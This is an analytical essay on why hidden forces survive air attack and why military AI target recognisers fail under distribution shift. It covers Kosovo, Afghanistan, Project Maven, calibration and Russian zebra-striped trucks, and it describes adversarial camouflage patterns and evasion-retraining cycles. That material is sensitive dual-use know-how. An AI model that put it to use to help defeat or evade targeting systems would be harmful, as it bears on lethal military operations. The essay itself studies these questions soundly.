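Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report* gives the Pentagon's claims and the much lower figures of 14 tanks, 18 carriers and 20 guns, which Newsweek had taken from an unpublished Air Force document. Newsweek alleged a cover-up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* replied that the document was a working draft. Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, gives NATO's assessment for armoured vehicles and the wrecks that support it, including the lower count of 12 carriers.

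NATO investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent reports that 26 left wrecks, 67 had support from several other sources, 19 were duplicate reports, 60 could not be confirmed and nine had hit decoys. NATO explained the missing wrecks by saying that armies routinely tow damaged vehicles away for repair or spare parts. That is true, so 26 is a minimum. Adding the 67 strikes supported by other sources gives 93, but that would mean the Serbs drove or hauled away about seven of every ten vehicles that NATO hit. The real number is probably between 26 and 93, and the evidence doesn't narrow it much further.

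NATO's investigators found that only nine strikes, about 5% of the total, had hit decoys, although some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes may have hit decoys as well. The Los Angeles Times (1999), by contrast, reported that many of the supposedly damaged tanks were made of wood and plastic sheeting.

Air defence probably mattered more. Haun, a pilot in the campaign, recalls staying above 10,000 feet to avoid guns and shoulder-launched missiles. From there he watched Serbian troops drive between villages in civilian vehicles that his rules forbade him to attack. So air defences gave the Serbs a good deal of protection without shooting down many aircraft.

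Kosovo is weaker evidence against precision weapons than people often suppose, because NATO used few of them on tanks. In a letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a critic of NATO's figures wrote that only 40 of the 956 munitions used to achieve the 181 claimed hits were precision-guided. Yugoslavia also withdrew in the end, as NATO had demanded, even though the bombing had not destroyed most of its army.

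### The same mountains, two kinds of defender

Afghanistan allows a better comparison because the same attacker fought defenders of very different skill within a few months. In late 2001, small teams of American commandos directed guided bombs onto the Taliban while allied Afghan militias advanced. *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle, 2002) draws on 46 interviews with participants and a visit to the battlefields.

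At first the bombing was devastating. Taliban fighters stood on ridge crests, where they were easier to see against the sky, and wandered out to look at bomb craters while the commandos were still watching. Observers at Bishqab spotted them from 8 to 10 kilometres away.

Al-Qaeda's better-trained foreign fighters used similar ground differently. They dug positions with overhead cover, spread out, stayed off the radio and built dummy positions to attract bombs. South of Kandahar in December, a group of them crept along dry stream beds to within 100 to 200 metres of American and allied troops before anyone noticed. Some Afghan Taliban were learning too. By 22 October, about two weeks into the bombing, commandos were reporting vehicles smeared with mud as camouflage.

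In March 2002 the Americans attacked al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley in Operation Anaconda. They first trained every available surveillance system on an area of ten kilometres by ten. Biddle found that this search had located fewer than half of the positions that the troops eventually identified. The true share may have been lower, because the troops may have missed some positions too. Estimates of enemy numbers were also unreliable, ranging from 168 to more than 1,000, and the planners used the low one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

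Finding a position did not guarantee its destruction either. On a hill the Americans called Objective Ginger, defenders survived more than a week of heavy bombing and fired on the infantry who reached them. One command post there had five craters from 2,000-pound bombs around it, but its garrison fought until the infantry overran it. During a prison uprising at the Qala-i-Jangi fortress the previous November, the Americans knew exactly which underground rooms the prisoners were in. Seven 2,000-pound bombs and several gunships failed to force them out, and they surrendered only after their opponents flooded the rooms with cold water.

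The Americans and their allies still took the Shah-i-Kot valley, with eight Americans killed. According to Biddle, they found most of the hidden positions by advancing on ground that al-Qaeda had to hold, which forced the defenders to shoot and reveal where they were. Biddle was testing his own theory, but he judged each group's skill by what it did before the bombs fell, such as standing on a crest or digging under a rock, rather than by whether it survived.

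### Lebanon and Nagorno-Karabakh

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had years to prepare for its 2006 war with Israel. It dug bunkers across southern Lebanon and hid thousands of short-range rockets in villages, orchards and valleys, where many of its fighters had grown up. Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the larger, longer-range launchers early on, aided by prewar intelligence. The small rockets were harder to destroy because a few men could set one up and leave before it fired. Hezbollah launched about 4,000 rockets in 34 days and kept up heavy fire to the end, whereas Iraq's launches had declined during the 1991 war. Israel sent in large ground forces only in the last days. Hiding did not prevent serious losses, and estimates of Hezbollah's dead range from about 250, by its own count, to more than 500, by Israel's. But Israel's official inquiry noted that a few thousand fighters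 had held out for weeks against an army with full control of the air.

Hills gave Armenian forces much less protection in 2020, when Azerbaijan attacked them in and around the mountainous region of Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan sent old biplanes, converted to fly without pilots, over the front as bait. When Armenian air-defence crews reacted, they exposed themselves to Turkish-made drones carrying guided bombs and to Israeli-made drones that dived into their targets. Most of the Armenian systems were ageing Soviet designs that coped badly with small drones. Once many of these systems were gone, the drones could circle for hours over tanks and guns in open-topped pits, which gave some cover but did not hide them from above.

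Using published photographs and video, analysts counted more than 200 Armenian tanks destroyed or captured. Much of that material came from Azerbaijan's defence ministry, which had no reason to publish its misses, but footage of a wreck is still better evidence than a pilot's report. The war lasted 44 days and ended with Armenia giving up most of the territory it had held. Drones contributed a great deal to that outcome, but infantry had to take the ground. Azerbaijani soldiers climbed through wooded hills to capture the town of Shusha, often in weather too poor for drones, and Armenia accepted terms within days. Calcara and colleagues attribute the drones' success to the imbalance between the two sides, and Armenia's old air defences and roofless pits are consistent with that explanation.

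### What terrain did, and what skill did

Rough ground was neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. Iraqi launcher crews lasted six weeks in a desert, while mountains did little to protect the Taliban on their ridges or Armenian tanks in open pits. Terrain offers places to hide, but troops have to know how to use them. The Afghan comparison is the strongest evidence for this, because the attacker and the country stayed the same while the defenders' behaviour changed. Comparisons between wars are weaker evidence because the weapons, weather and politics also differed.

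Air defence helped hidden forces survive but was not essential. Guns and missiles kept aircraft high over Kosovo and parts of Laos, which made hidden vehicles harder to see. Iraq's launchers, however, survived even though the coalition controlled the skies.

A ground attack made more difference because defenders could no longer sit still. North Vietnamese drivers and Serbian tank crews could usually wait for aircraft to leave, but al-Qaeda's fighters in the Shah-i-Kot and Iraqi tank crews near Kuwait could not wait out infantry and armour. But the attacking troops had to be good enough. In 1971, about 17,000 South Vietnamese soldiers entered Laos to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, with strong American air support. Nalty records that some 45% of them were killed, wounded or missing within weeks, while North Vietnam rerouted its trucks to the west.

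## Why does a target recogniser fail on ground it was not trained on?

The defenders who survived in Laos, Kosovo and the Shah-i-Kot mostly did so by staying out of sight. A recognition model can miss even a vehicle in full view of the camera if the scene differs from its training images. A heavy snowfall can change the scene enough to cause this, so the defender may not have to do anything.

### What distribution shift means

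A distribution describes how often each combination of image and correct label occurs. Training adjusts a model's weights to make the average penalty for errors as small as possible over one distribution, P, which the training images represent. In the field, the average penalty that matters is over a second distribution, Q, which covers whatever the camera records. Distribution shift means that Q differs from P. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) points out that machine learning normally assumes the two are the same. When they differ, training offers little guidance about which weights will work on Q. If the training images are all summer photographs, two sets of weights can give the same answers on every one of them but opposite answers about a tank in snow, and the penalty does not favour the correct set.

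Ordinary tests can hide a recogniser's poor performance in conditions that are rare in the test images. Suppose a recogniser labels 90% of images correctly in clear weather and 30% in snow. If 5% of the test images show snow, its score is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30%, or 87%. In a winter with snow on the ground half the time, its accuracy falls to 60%, and in a week of unbroken snow to 30%. An engineer who wants a better test score also has little reason to work on snow. Raising clear-weather accuracy from 90% to 92% adds 1.9 points to the score, while doubling accuracy in snow from 30% to 60% adds only 1.5.

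Researchers sort shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image does not. Snow, for example, changes how a tank looks, but the correct label is still "tank". This is the easiest kind of shift to fix, at least in principle, because the model could be trained on enough labelled photographs of tanks in snow.

In label shift, some types of target become rarer or more common while each type looks the same as before. The earlier detector catches 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, so with 100 launchers among 10,000 objects, 31% of its flags were correct. If the enemy sends 90 of the launchers to another front, the detector produces 9 true flags and still 198 false ones, so only about 4% are correct. An analyst who knew the new mix of vehicles could correct the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule, but that mix is usually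 part of what the analyst is trying to find out.

Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same image. If soldiers start travelling in civilian vans, as Serbian troops used civilian vehicles in Kosovo, a picture of a van that was once correctly labelled "civilian" may now need the label "military". Training on more photographs may not help, because a soldier's van and a plumber's van can look identical. A model retrained to flag vans would flag the plumber's too. A neighbour who knows whose van it is has information that isn't in the image.

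### Maven away from the desert

The best-known military case is Maven, the American targeting programme. In tests in Somalia in 2017, its early algorithms mistook clouds for flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. A year later in Afghanistan, the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. It improved, but models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

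Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that its rate could fall below 30% in snow. Those figures are now out of date, and they don't measure speed, which is Maven's great advantage. An analyst watching one video feed took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking towards the site of an imminent strike. When Maven's developers ran the same video, the system detected him in under a second. But long after its arrival in Ukraine, Maven still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, it would make 1,000 false detections over an area of ten kilometres by ten, the size of the search before Operation Anaconda.

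Moving from Afghanistan to the Philippines changes the vegetation, light, buildings and clothing at once, so we cannot tell which change caused the drop. Ngu and colleagues isolated the effect of weather by changing only the weather in simulated aerial images of a virtual city. They trained six copies of the same detector on 1,000 images each, one on clear weather and the others each mostly on one of rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves. They measured F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

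The clear-weather model scored 0.68 on new clear images. On three test sets that mixed several kinds of bad weather, it scored 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41, and in the worst of them it found only 14% of the objects. Scores also fell for the models trained in bad weather, but only to between 0.31 and 0.57. Training in fog evidently helped somewhat with a mixture of rain, snow and dust. The experiment shows that weather alone can cause a large drop, but the objects were things like pedestrians and vehicles in a simulated city, so the drop may be a different size on a battlefield.

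### Learned shortcuts

Training strengthens any pattern that reduces the model's errors on the training images, even if the pattern has nothing to do with the target. If most of the tanks in those images are in muddy fields, the model learns to treat mud as evidence of a tank. It then scores well on similar images but can miss a tank on a street or mistake a tractor in mud for a tank.

Radar experiments show that a recogniser can learn to identify vehicles from the ground around them. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image, and works at night and through cloud. Much research on it uses MSTAR, a 1990s set of radar images of mostly Soviet-designed vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a network trained only on the background around each vehicle identified the vehicles better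 than chance. The vehicles had all stood in a single grass field, so the network presumably used small differences in the surrounding ground.

The usual test on this dataset does little to expose such shortcuts. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), the training images show the vehicles from above at an angle of 17 degrees, and the test images at 15. Both sets show the same individual vehicles, so the only T-72 in the test is the one from training. A high score under these conditions is weak evidence that the model would recognise a different T-72 in a different field.

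Viewing angle can become a shortcut too. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* also found that when engineers had images from a new angle for only some vehicle types, models got worse at recognising the other types and mostly mislabelled them as types that had such images. An army that adds new images of only the vehicles it has seen could therefore make its recogniser worse at spotting the rest. With ordinary cameras, a change of angle can also hide the features a model depends on. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) notes that detectors trained on ground-level photographs rely on features such as wheels, which are not visible from directly above.

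Engineers can try to reduce a recogniser's reliance on background by placing the same vehicles in many different scenes during training. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tried this on a synthetic test with four types of civilian vehicle in four settings, such as urban and off-road, where the setting was a misleading clue to the type. Most standard methods failed almost completely. Background swapping matched the overall accuracy of the best rival method, which needed an exact outline of every vehicle. Swapping breaks the link between a vehicle and its surroundings, but the model can still rely on paint colour or viewing angle.

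### Confident and wrong

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a low confidence score, because a person can then check it. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

An experimental US Air Force target recogniser was poorly calibrated on data unlike its training data. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in 2021, and Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers trained the program on data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then tested it on data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right perhaps 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. A commander who trusted that score would expect 10 errors in 100 answers and get about 75.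 Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we cannot tell from his account how much each mattered.

The way models calculate confidence helps explain such results. A typical recogniser produces a raw score for each label, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total. Raw scores of 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "nothing of interest" become e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or 94% for "tank". The percentages always add up to 100 across the model's labels. A combine harvester should count as "nothing of interest", but if no training image under that label resembled one, the model could give it almost any raw scores, including a high one for "tank". Training also keeps pushing confidence up after the model labels every training image correctly, because the penalty it minimises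 continues to shrink as the probability of the correct label approaches 100%.

One common correction divides all the raw scores by a constant before the calculation. Dividing by 2 lowers the 94% to 74% without changing which label ranks highest. Engineers choose the constant by comparing confidence with accuracy on images they kept out of training. If all those images show summer, the corrected percentages are reliable only for summer images.

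### Too few photographs

Collecting more varied data is the most direct remedy, but armies often can't do it. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, a dissertation at the University of Turku in Finland, argues that data is the main constraint on military AI. One of the six publications it draws on is a study of sonar images in which models failed because the sensor data was poor. Defense One's article on the Air Force test notes that militaries may have many images of one kind, such as overhead views, and very few of any other. They can't film Russian air-defence missiles from every angle, as developers of driverless cars can with pedestrians.

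Even rich militaries lack training data for some targets. Maven's training set held at least 4 million labelled images, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*, and a single algorithm might need 10,000. But when its developers wanted to build a submarine finder, they learned that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its submarine-hunting aircraft after every mission. The developers kept only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for use in Ukraine in 2021–22.

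Synthetic images can fill some of the gaps in training data. In *Exploring Syn-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Military Target Detection*, Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2025) used a video-game engine to make about 6,000 images of tanks, artillery, soldiers and other targets in forests and deserts. They scored detectors out of 100 with mAP50, which measures how well a detector finds and names objects and counts a detection only if its box overlaps the true one closely enough. A detector trained only on the synthetic images scored 15.3 on real photographs, compared with 80.4 for the same type of detector trained on real photographs. Training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards gave 80.1, so the synthetic images did not improve this score, although they did improve a stricter one. A different detector reached 84.5 with the two-stage method.

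Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO got more from synthetic data in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026). They trained a detector to distinguish 15 types of military vehicle. It scored 26.6 when trained only on simulated images from 3D models, but adding those images to real photographs helped a good deal. The team also used an image generator, guided by outlines of the 3D models, to make more varied pictures.

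| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, simulated and generated | 82.7 | 89.3 |

When a recogniser had only eight real photographs of each vehicle to train on, adding synthetic images helped almost as much as adding sixteen more real ones. That could matter a lot to an army with so few photographs of a new enemy launcher. However, the test and real training photographs all came from the web, and most of the test photographs showed vehicles close up. The experiment therefore measures how well synthetic data makes up for a shortage of real photographs, but gives much less evidence about whether it helps with snow, distance or branches over the turret. Synthetic scenes also include only the conditions their designers thought of.

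Adding a second type of sensor helps when a condition affects only one of them, such as fog that blocks a camera's view but not a radar's. But each sensor needs its own labelled data, and Jeong and colleagues note that radar images are costly to obtain and process. Radar recognisers also rely on shortcuts. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) describes models that focus on background clutter and perform much worse when the background is new. Identifying a vehicle as a van with both sensors still doesn't show whether soldiers are using it.

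### Warnings and retraining

Since no training set covers everything, engineers also try to detect inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Software can compare an image with the categories the model knows and raise a warning if nothing matches well. But a snow-covered tank and a combine harvester may both look unfamiliar, and the army wants the system to report only the tank. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a standard method became much worse at detecting objects from unknown categories when the known objects also changed in appearance. Newer methods, which also compare each image with a list of unrelated categories, were less affected.

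Flagging likely errors doesn't help find missed targets either. Ngu and colleagues added rules that discard detections likely to be wrong. In the hardest weather, these rules raised the share of the clear-weather model's detections that were correct from 16% to 54%, but the share of objects it found fell from 14% to 13%. Fewer false alarms would save staff time and might save civilian lives, but the defender's hidden vehicles would be no easier to find.

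Local fine-tuning, continuing a model's training on images from the place where it will work, goes further. *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* (Moore, 2023) proposes a cycle in which soldiers measure which objects a model is uncertain about, collect and label local images of them, retrain the model and return it to the field. The paper has no test results, but American staff had done something similar in 2022. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that Maven was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded. Engineers gathered more satellite images and retrained the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and the system began to find targets.

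That is good evidence that this kind of gap can close quickly, but the case was favourable because a column of tanks on a road is easy to photograph and label. A tank that nobody spots under its nets never enters the new training set, so retraining on local images can leave a model as weak as before on well-hidden targets. An enemy can also deliberately change its appearance once the new model is in use.

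### Do general models narrow the gap?

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, learn from far broader collections than military recognisers do. Broader training might reduce distribution shift, since fewer scenes would be new, and some results support this. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested detectors that look for landmines on the surface from drones and ground robots. All of them lost accuracy on unfamiliar scenes, but the mAP50 score of the most robust, RF-DETR-L, fell only from 88.0 to 79.9. RF-DETR builds on a model trained on a very large collection of images, which may explain its resilience. Using a larger version of the same detector did not reliably help. In radar, however, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* found that a large model trained on many radar images relied on the background more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs,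 and that the large model did not solve the problem of new scenes.

*RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of general models on drone images. It tested 30 models on more than 35,000 questions about civilian vehicles photographed from drones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 59.9 out of 100, while the three models built specially for aerial and satellite images scored 8.3 or less. Part of that gap may come from formatting, since an answer in the wrong format scored zero. GPT-6 Astra was excellent at some tasks, such as locating in one photograph a vehicle shown in another, where it scored 96.8.

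GPT-6 Astra, a leading 2026 model, was poor at identifying a vehicle's make and model. It scored 14.0 from a single image and 26.3 when the researchers combined its answers across all views of the vehicle, though the scoring was strict and accepted no alternative names. Across eight of the tasks, its score also fell by about 16 points between the lowest and highest flights, and by about 12 as the camera tilted from 30 degrees to straight down.

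Other tests gave mixed results. *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) asked people and seven vision-language models to match a vehicle seen from the front with a later view of its rear. People were right 94% of the time, and the models were considerably less reliable. In *RRS-10K* (2026), a test on rare kinds of aerial and satellite image, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 64% on multiple-choice questions, while the much older GPT-4o averaged 70%. Together, these results suggest that general models have narrowed the gap in locating and matching objects more than in naming them precisely. The tests by Zhou and colleagues and in *Front-to-Back* used ordinary civilian vehicles, so military vehicles under nets or without turrets could well be harder to recognise.

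The size of these models limits where armies can use them. Zhou and colleagues timed 26 of the smaller ones, and the most accurate took about eight seconds per question on a data-centre processor. A headquarters searching satellite images can wait that long, but a drone in the last seconds of its flight can't. The drone's recogniser will therefore probably remain a small, narrowly trained model, the kind most likely to fail on unfamiliar ground.

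## Can a defender fool the machine on purpose, and how fast does the machine catch up?

Unlike the weather, an enemy can look for the appearance that a model handles worst, adopt it, and change again once the model has learned it. The recogniser in the earlier example, right 90% of the time in clear weather and 30% in snow, does badly only when it snows. An enemy who found a paint scheme with the same effect could use it on every truck and keep the recogniser's accuracy at 30% all year.

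The enemy doesn't need access to the model to find a weakness like this. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, describes an example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a system to detect people while a group of Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. It detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled up under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself with fir branches.

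The system had learned what walking people look like, whereas a human sentry would have noticed someone giggling inside a box. But this was one informal test of an early system after a week of training, and the engineers could presumably have added somersaults to the training data the next day. The Marines' tricks would also be useless, or worse, if a person were watching too.

### The striped trucks

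Photographs of Russian military trucks painted in bold black-and-white patterns began to circulate at the end of May 2026. Ukraine was then using drones, including the Hornet, to hunt supply trucks far behind the front. *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), from the Belarusian news site Charter 97, cites an open-source project that counted more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the paint covered most of the outside of Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks, including the wheels and tyres. Some trucks had zebra stripes and others had a swirling, leaf-like design. RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might be a second stage, painted after the stripes. Newdick had recorded both designs by 1 June, however, so different workshops may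 simply have chosen different designs.

The trucks resembled the "dazzle" warships of the First World War, whose patterns made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express pointed out that recognition software doesn't rely on those judgments (cited in Khomenko, *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*), so the ships' record is little help in predicting how the trucks will fare.

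Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays a report in The Telegraph, says the Hornet's software learned from thousands of hours of video of Russian military vehicles, presumably almost none of them striped. De Cubber, the Belgian specialist, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's database would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint makes the trucks look unlike the data the classifier was trained on. He expected any one design to work only briefly, because engineers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted trucks. The Russians could then change the paint, and the cycle would start again.

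A somewhat better supported precedent dates from 2023, when Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on top. Moore gave no figures, but she worked for a military that uses such models and had no obvious reason to overstate how well the tyres worked.

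Many people who commented on the striped trucks were scornful, including Russians. Charter 97 reports that the Russian military channel Two Majors joked that the paint would help only a KAMAZ driving in a herd of zebras. The channel also said that Perplexity, Gemini and Grok had all recognised both the truck and its camouflage, but these are large general systems, and the small recogniser on a drone could well do worse. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, promising to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos", though he would probably have said the same if the paint were working.

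The paint may also fail against thermal cameras. Defense Express says it would not affect them. Newdick says infrared sensors may have no trouble with the patterns, especially at longer wavelengths. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the result depends on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

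Striped paint becomes more useful for hiding trucks as Ukraine hands more of the searching to software. The most common objection is that a person sees through the disguise at once. *The Economist* made this point in July, in an article that Infobae carried in Spanish as *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), arguing that people still fly most combat drones remotely and that the markings are unlikely to fool them. The objection is correct, but only for trucks the operator is looking at. Suppose the software flags 80% of green trucks and 40% of striped ones, and an operator watching the video independently notices half of all trucks. Together they find 90% of the green trucks and 70% of the striped ones. If the same operator has to watch several drones and notices only 10% of trucks unaided, together they find 82% of the green trucks and 46% of the striped ones. The paint would be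 a liability wherever a person is doing the searching, since striped trucks are much more conspicuous than green ones.

Nobody has published a measurement of how the paint affects losses. Vesti.bg cites the monitoring group Tochnyi, which geolocated 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, but that count doesn't separate painted trucks from plain ones. Even a count that did could mislead. If Russian units painted the trucks that drove the most dangerous roads, painted trucks could burn more often than plain ones even if the paint helped.

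### What ordinary camouflage does to a recogniser

Experiments on more conventional camouflage give some idea of what to expect. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on plain photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. They tested it on photographs of seven of those types, with and without camouflage. Its score, which combines naming the vehicle correctly with drawing a tight box around it, fell from 86.6 out of 100 without camouflage to 56.8 with it.

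Branches and nets lowered the detector's score the most, to 54.1 and 60.4. The detector scored 75.4 against multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor, but the researchers could find pictures of only four vehicle types with it. They attribute the difference to branches and nets breaking up a vehicle's outline, while multi-spectral camouflage mostly changes its surface.

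The stripes are also limited because paint changes only the surface. Another reason to doubt them is that the test used mostly close-up photographs taken from the ground. The vehicles were usually easy to see, so the hard part was telling one tank from another, whereas a drone hunting supply trucks may only need to recognise a truck.

However, high contrast may matter more than these results suggest. *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (2025), another study involving TNO, compared people with a small, fast detector on pictures of soldiers in different camouflage suits. The results for people and the detector mostly matched on which soldiers were well hidden. They differed at close range because the detector was particularly sensitive to high-contrast patterns that broke up the body's shape. A painted stripe can create a false edge in the image without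 changing the truck's real outline. It is still unknown which effect is stronger on a truck seen from above.

### Patterns made to mislead

Whoever painted the trucks was probably guessing. Researchers can do better by having a computer search for a pattern that a particular model handles badly, known as an adversarial pattern. In the best-known early example, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle in 2017 whose shell led a classifier to label it a rifle. Researchers soon suggested military uses. *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection* (2020) proposed patterns for aircraft and ships, which are hard to cover with nets.

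Camouflage designed to fool a detector can have a large effect. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, tested patterned clothing on computer-generated people. In the best case, the detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.26, compared with 0.70 for people in random patterns with the same colours. The drop therefore came from the arrangement of the shapes and not from their busy look, so stripes painted freehand are unlikely to work as well. The patterns also weakened related detectors that the researchers hadn't used to design them, which matters because an army rarely has a copy of its enemy's model.

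These patterns may not work as well outdoors. The researchers tested the Fraunhofer designs only on a computer, and recolouring them largely cancelled their effect, so dust and fading might do the same. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tested a pattern physically, on printed film covering a one-eighteenth scale model car. It misled detectors in about 66% to 73% of physical trials, less often than in simulation. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that distance, fog and rain can weaken such patterns by hiding the details they rely on. Using a pattern to hide a muddy truck from a drone 500 metres overhead would be harder than any of these tests.

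A known pattern can also make a vehicle easier to detect. Van Etten, in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, digitally placed ten published patterns on satellite images and trained a detector to look for the patterns themselves. It found them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. The test used the same ten patterns as the training, so it doesn't show that the detector would find a new one. But it supports Newdick's warning that Ukraine could train its drones to look for the trucks' stripes, since nothing else on the road looks like them. On a road shared with civilian traffic, zebra stripes also leave much less doubt than green paint about whose truck it is.

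### When the net gives the tank away

AI may also detect camouflage that works well on people. Factories print camouflage nets from templates, so the pattern repeats at regular intervals. A person looking at a hillside will probably miss the repetition, but software can look for it by comparing an image with a shifted copy of itself. When the shift equals the length of the template, the printed parts line up much better than real leaves would.

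Alexander Schwegmann, a camouflage researcher at Fraunhofer IOSB, warns in Saab's *Why camouflage designers can’t ignore AI* that overly uniform camouflage tends to make classification easier. He thinks AI is shifting the advantage towards detection. Saab makes camouflage and has an interest in selling a new generation of it, and its article doesn't measure how often software spots a repeated pattern. A net draped over a gun also folds and stretches, which would distort the pattern. The claim is plausible, but nobody has shown publicly how much uniformity matters in the field.

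Designers can respond by varying the patterns. In earlier work, Schwegmann (2022) looked for the best compromise between camouflage against people and camouflage against AI, which can conflict, as the striped trucks show. He expects adversarial patterns to supplement ordinary camouflage, not replace it, and calls their effects "sometimes quite fragile in the real world". He also says that AI still struggles with heavily concealed or partly hidden objects. Real branches laid over a gun don't repeat a fixed design that a detector could learn.

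### The retraining race

How long a new disguise works depends on how fast each side can change. Suppose the defender adopts a new appearance every D days. The attacker needs L days to notice it, collect and label images, retrain the model, test it and load it onto the drones. The model is then out of date for the first L days of every D:

share of time out of date = L ÷ D, up to a maximum of 100%

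If retraining takes 7 days and the defender repaints every 30, the model is out of date 23% of the time. If the defender repaints every 7 days, the model is always out of date, because each update arrives just as the pattern changes again. With the overnight retraining that Maven's engineers managed in 2022, a monthly repaint would leave the model out of date only about 3% of the time.

Ukraine has not said how long retraining for the striped trucks took. A spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that Ukraine was adapting continuously but declined to give specifics, and told *The Economist* that it was adapting faster than Russia. Ukraine's specialists have an unusual supply of drone video to label, and they can easily find striped trucks in it because the trucks are visible to any person. A few minutes of video contains thousands of frames, but successive frames are nearly identical, so a useful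 training set needs many striped trucks filmed from many angles and in different light.

Engineers may not have to wait for more photographs of real camouflage before retraining a detector. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to their photographs of plain vehicles, then retrained the detector on the mixture, which included no real camouflaged vehicles. Its score on real camouflage rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the points it had lost to camouflage, and it did no worse on plain vehicles. Even drawing crude black bars across the photographs raised the score to 62.6. An army could therefore start retraining from the first photograph of a new pattern on social media, or train on hundreds of invented patterns before the enemy paints any. The test set had only 303 camouflaged images and the team tried only one detector, so the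 size of the gain is uncertain.

The formula treats a model as either current or out of date, but an old model still catches some painted trucks, which is why training on many patterns matters. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that retraining takes 7 days and that an updated model finds 80% of painted trucks.

| Defender repaints every | Model out of date | Trucks found if new paint cuts detection to 40% | Trucks found if new paint cuts detection to 70% |
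| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 23% | 71% | 78% |
| 14 days | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 7 days | 100% | 40% | 70% |

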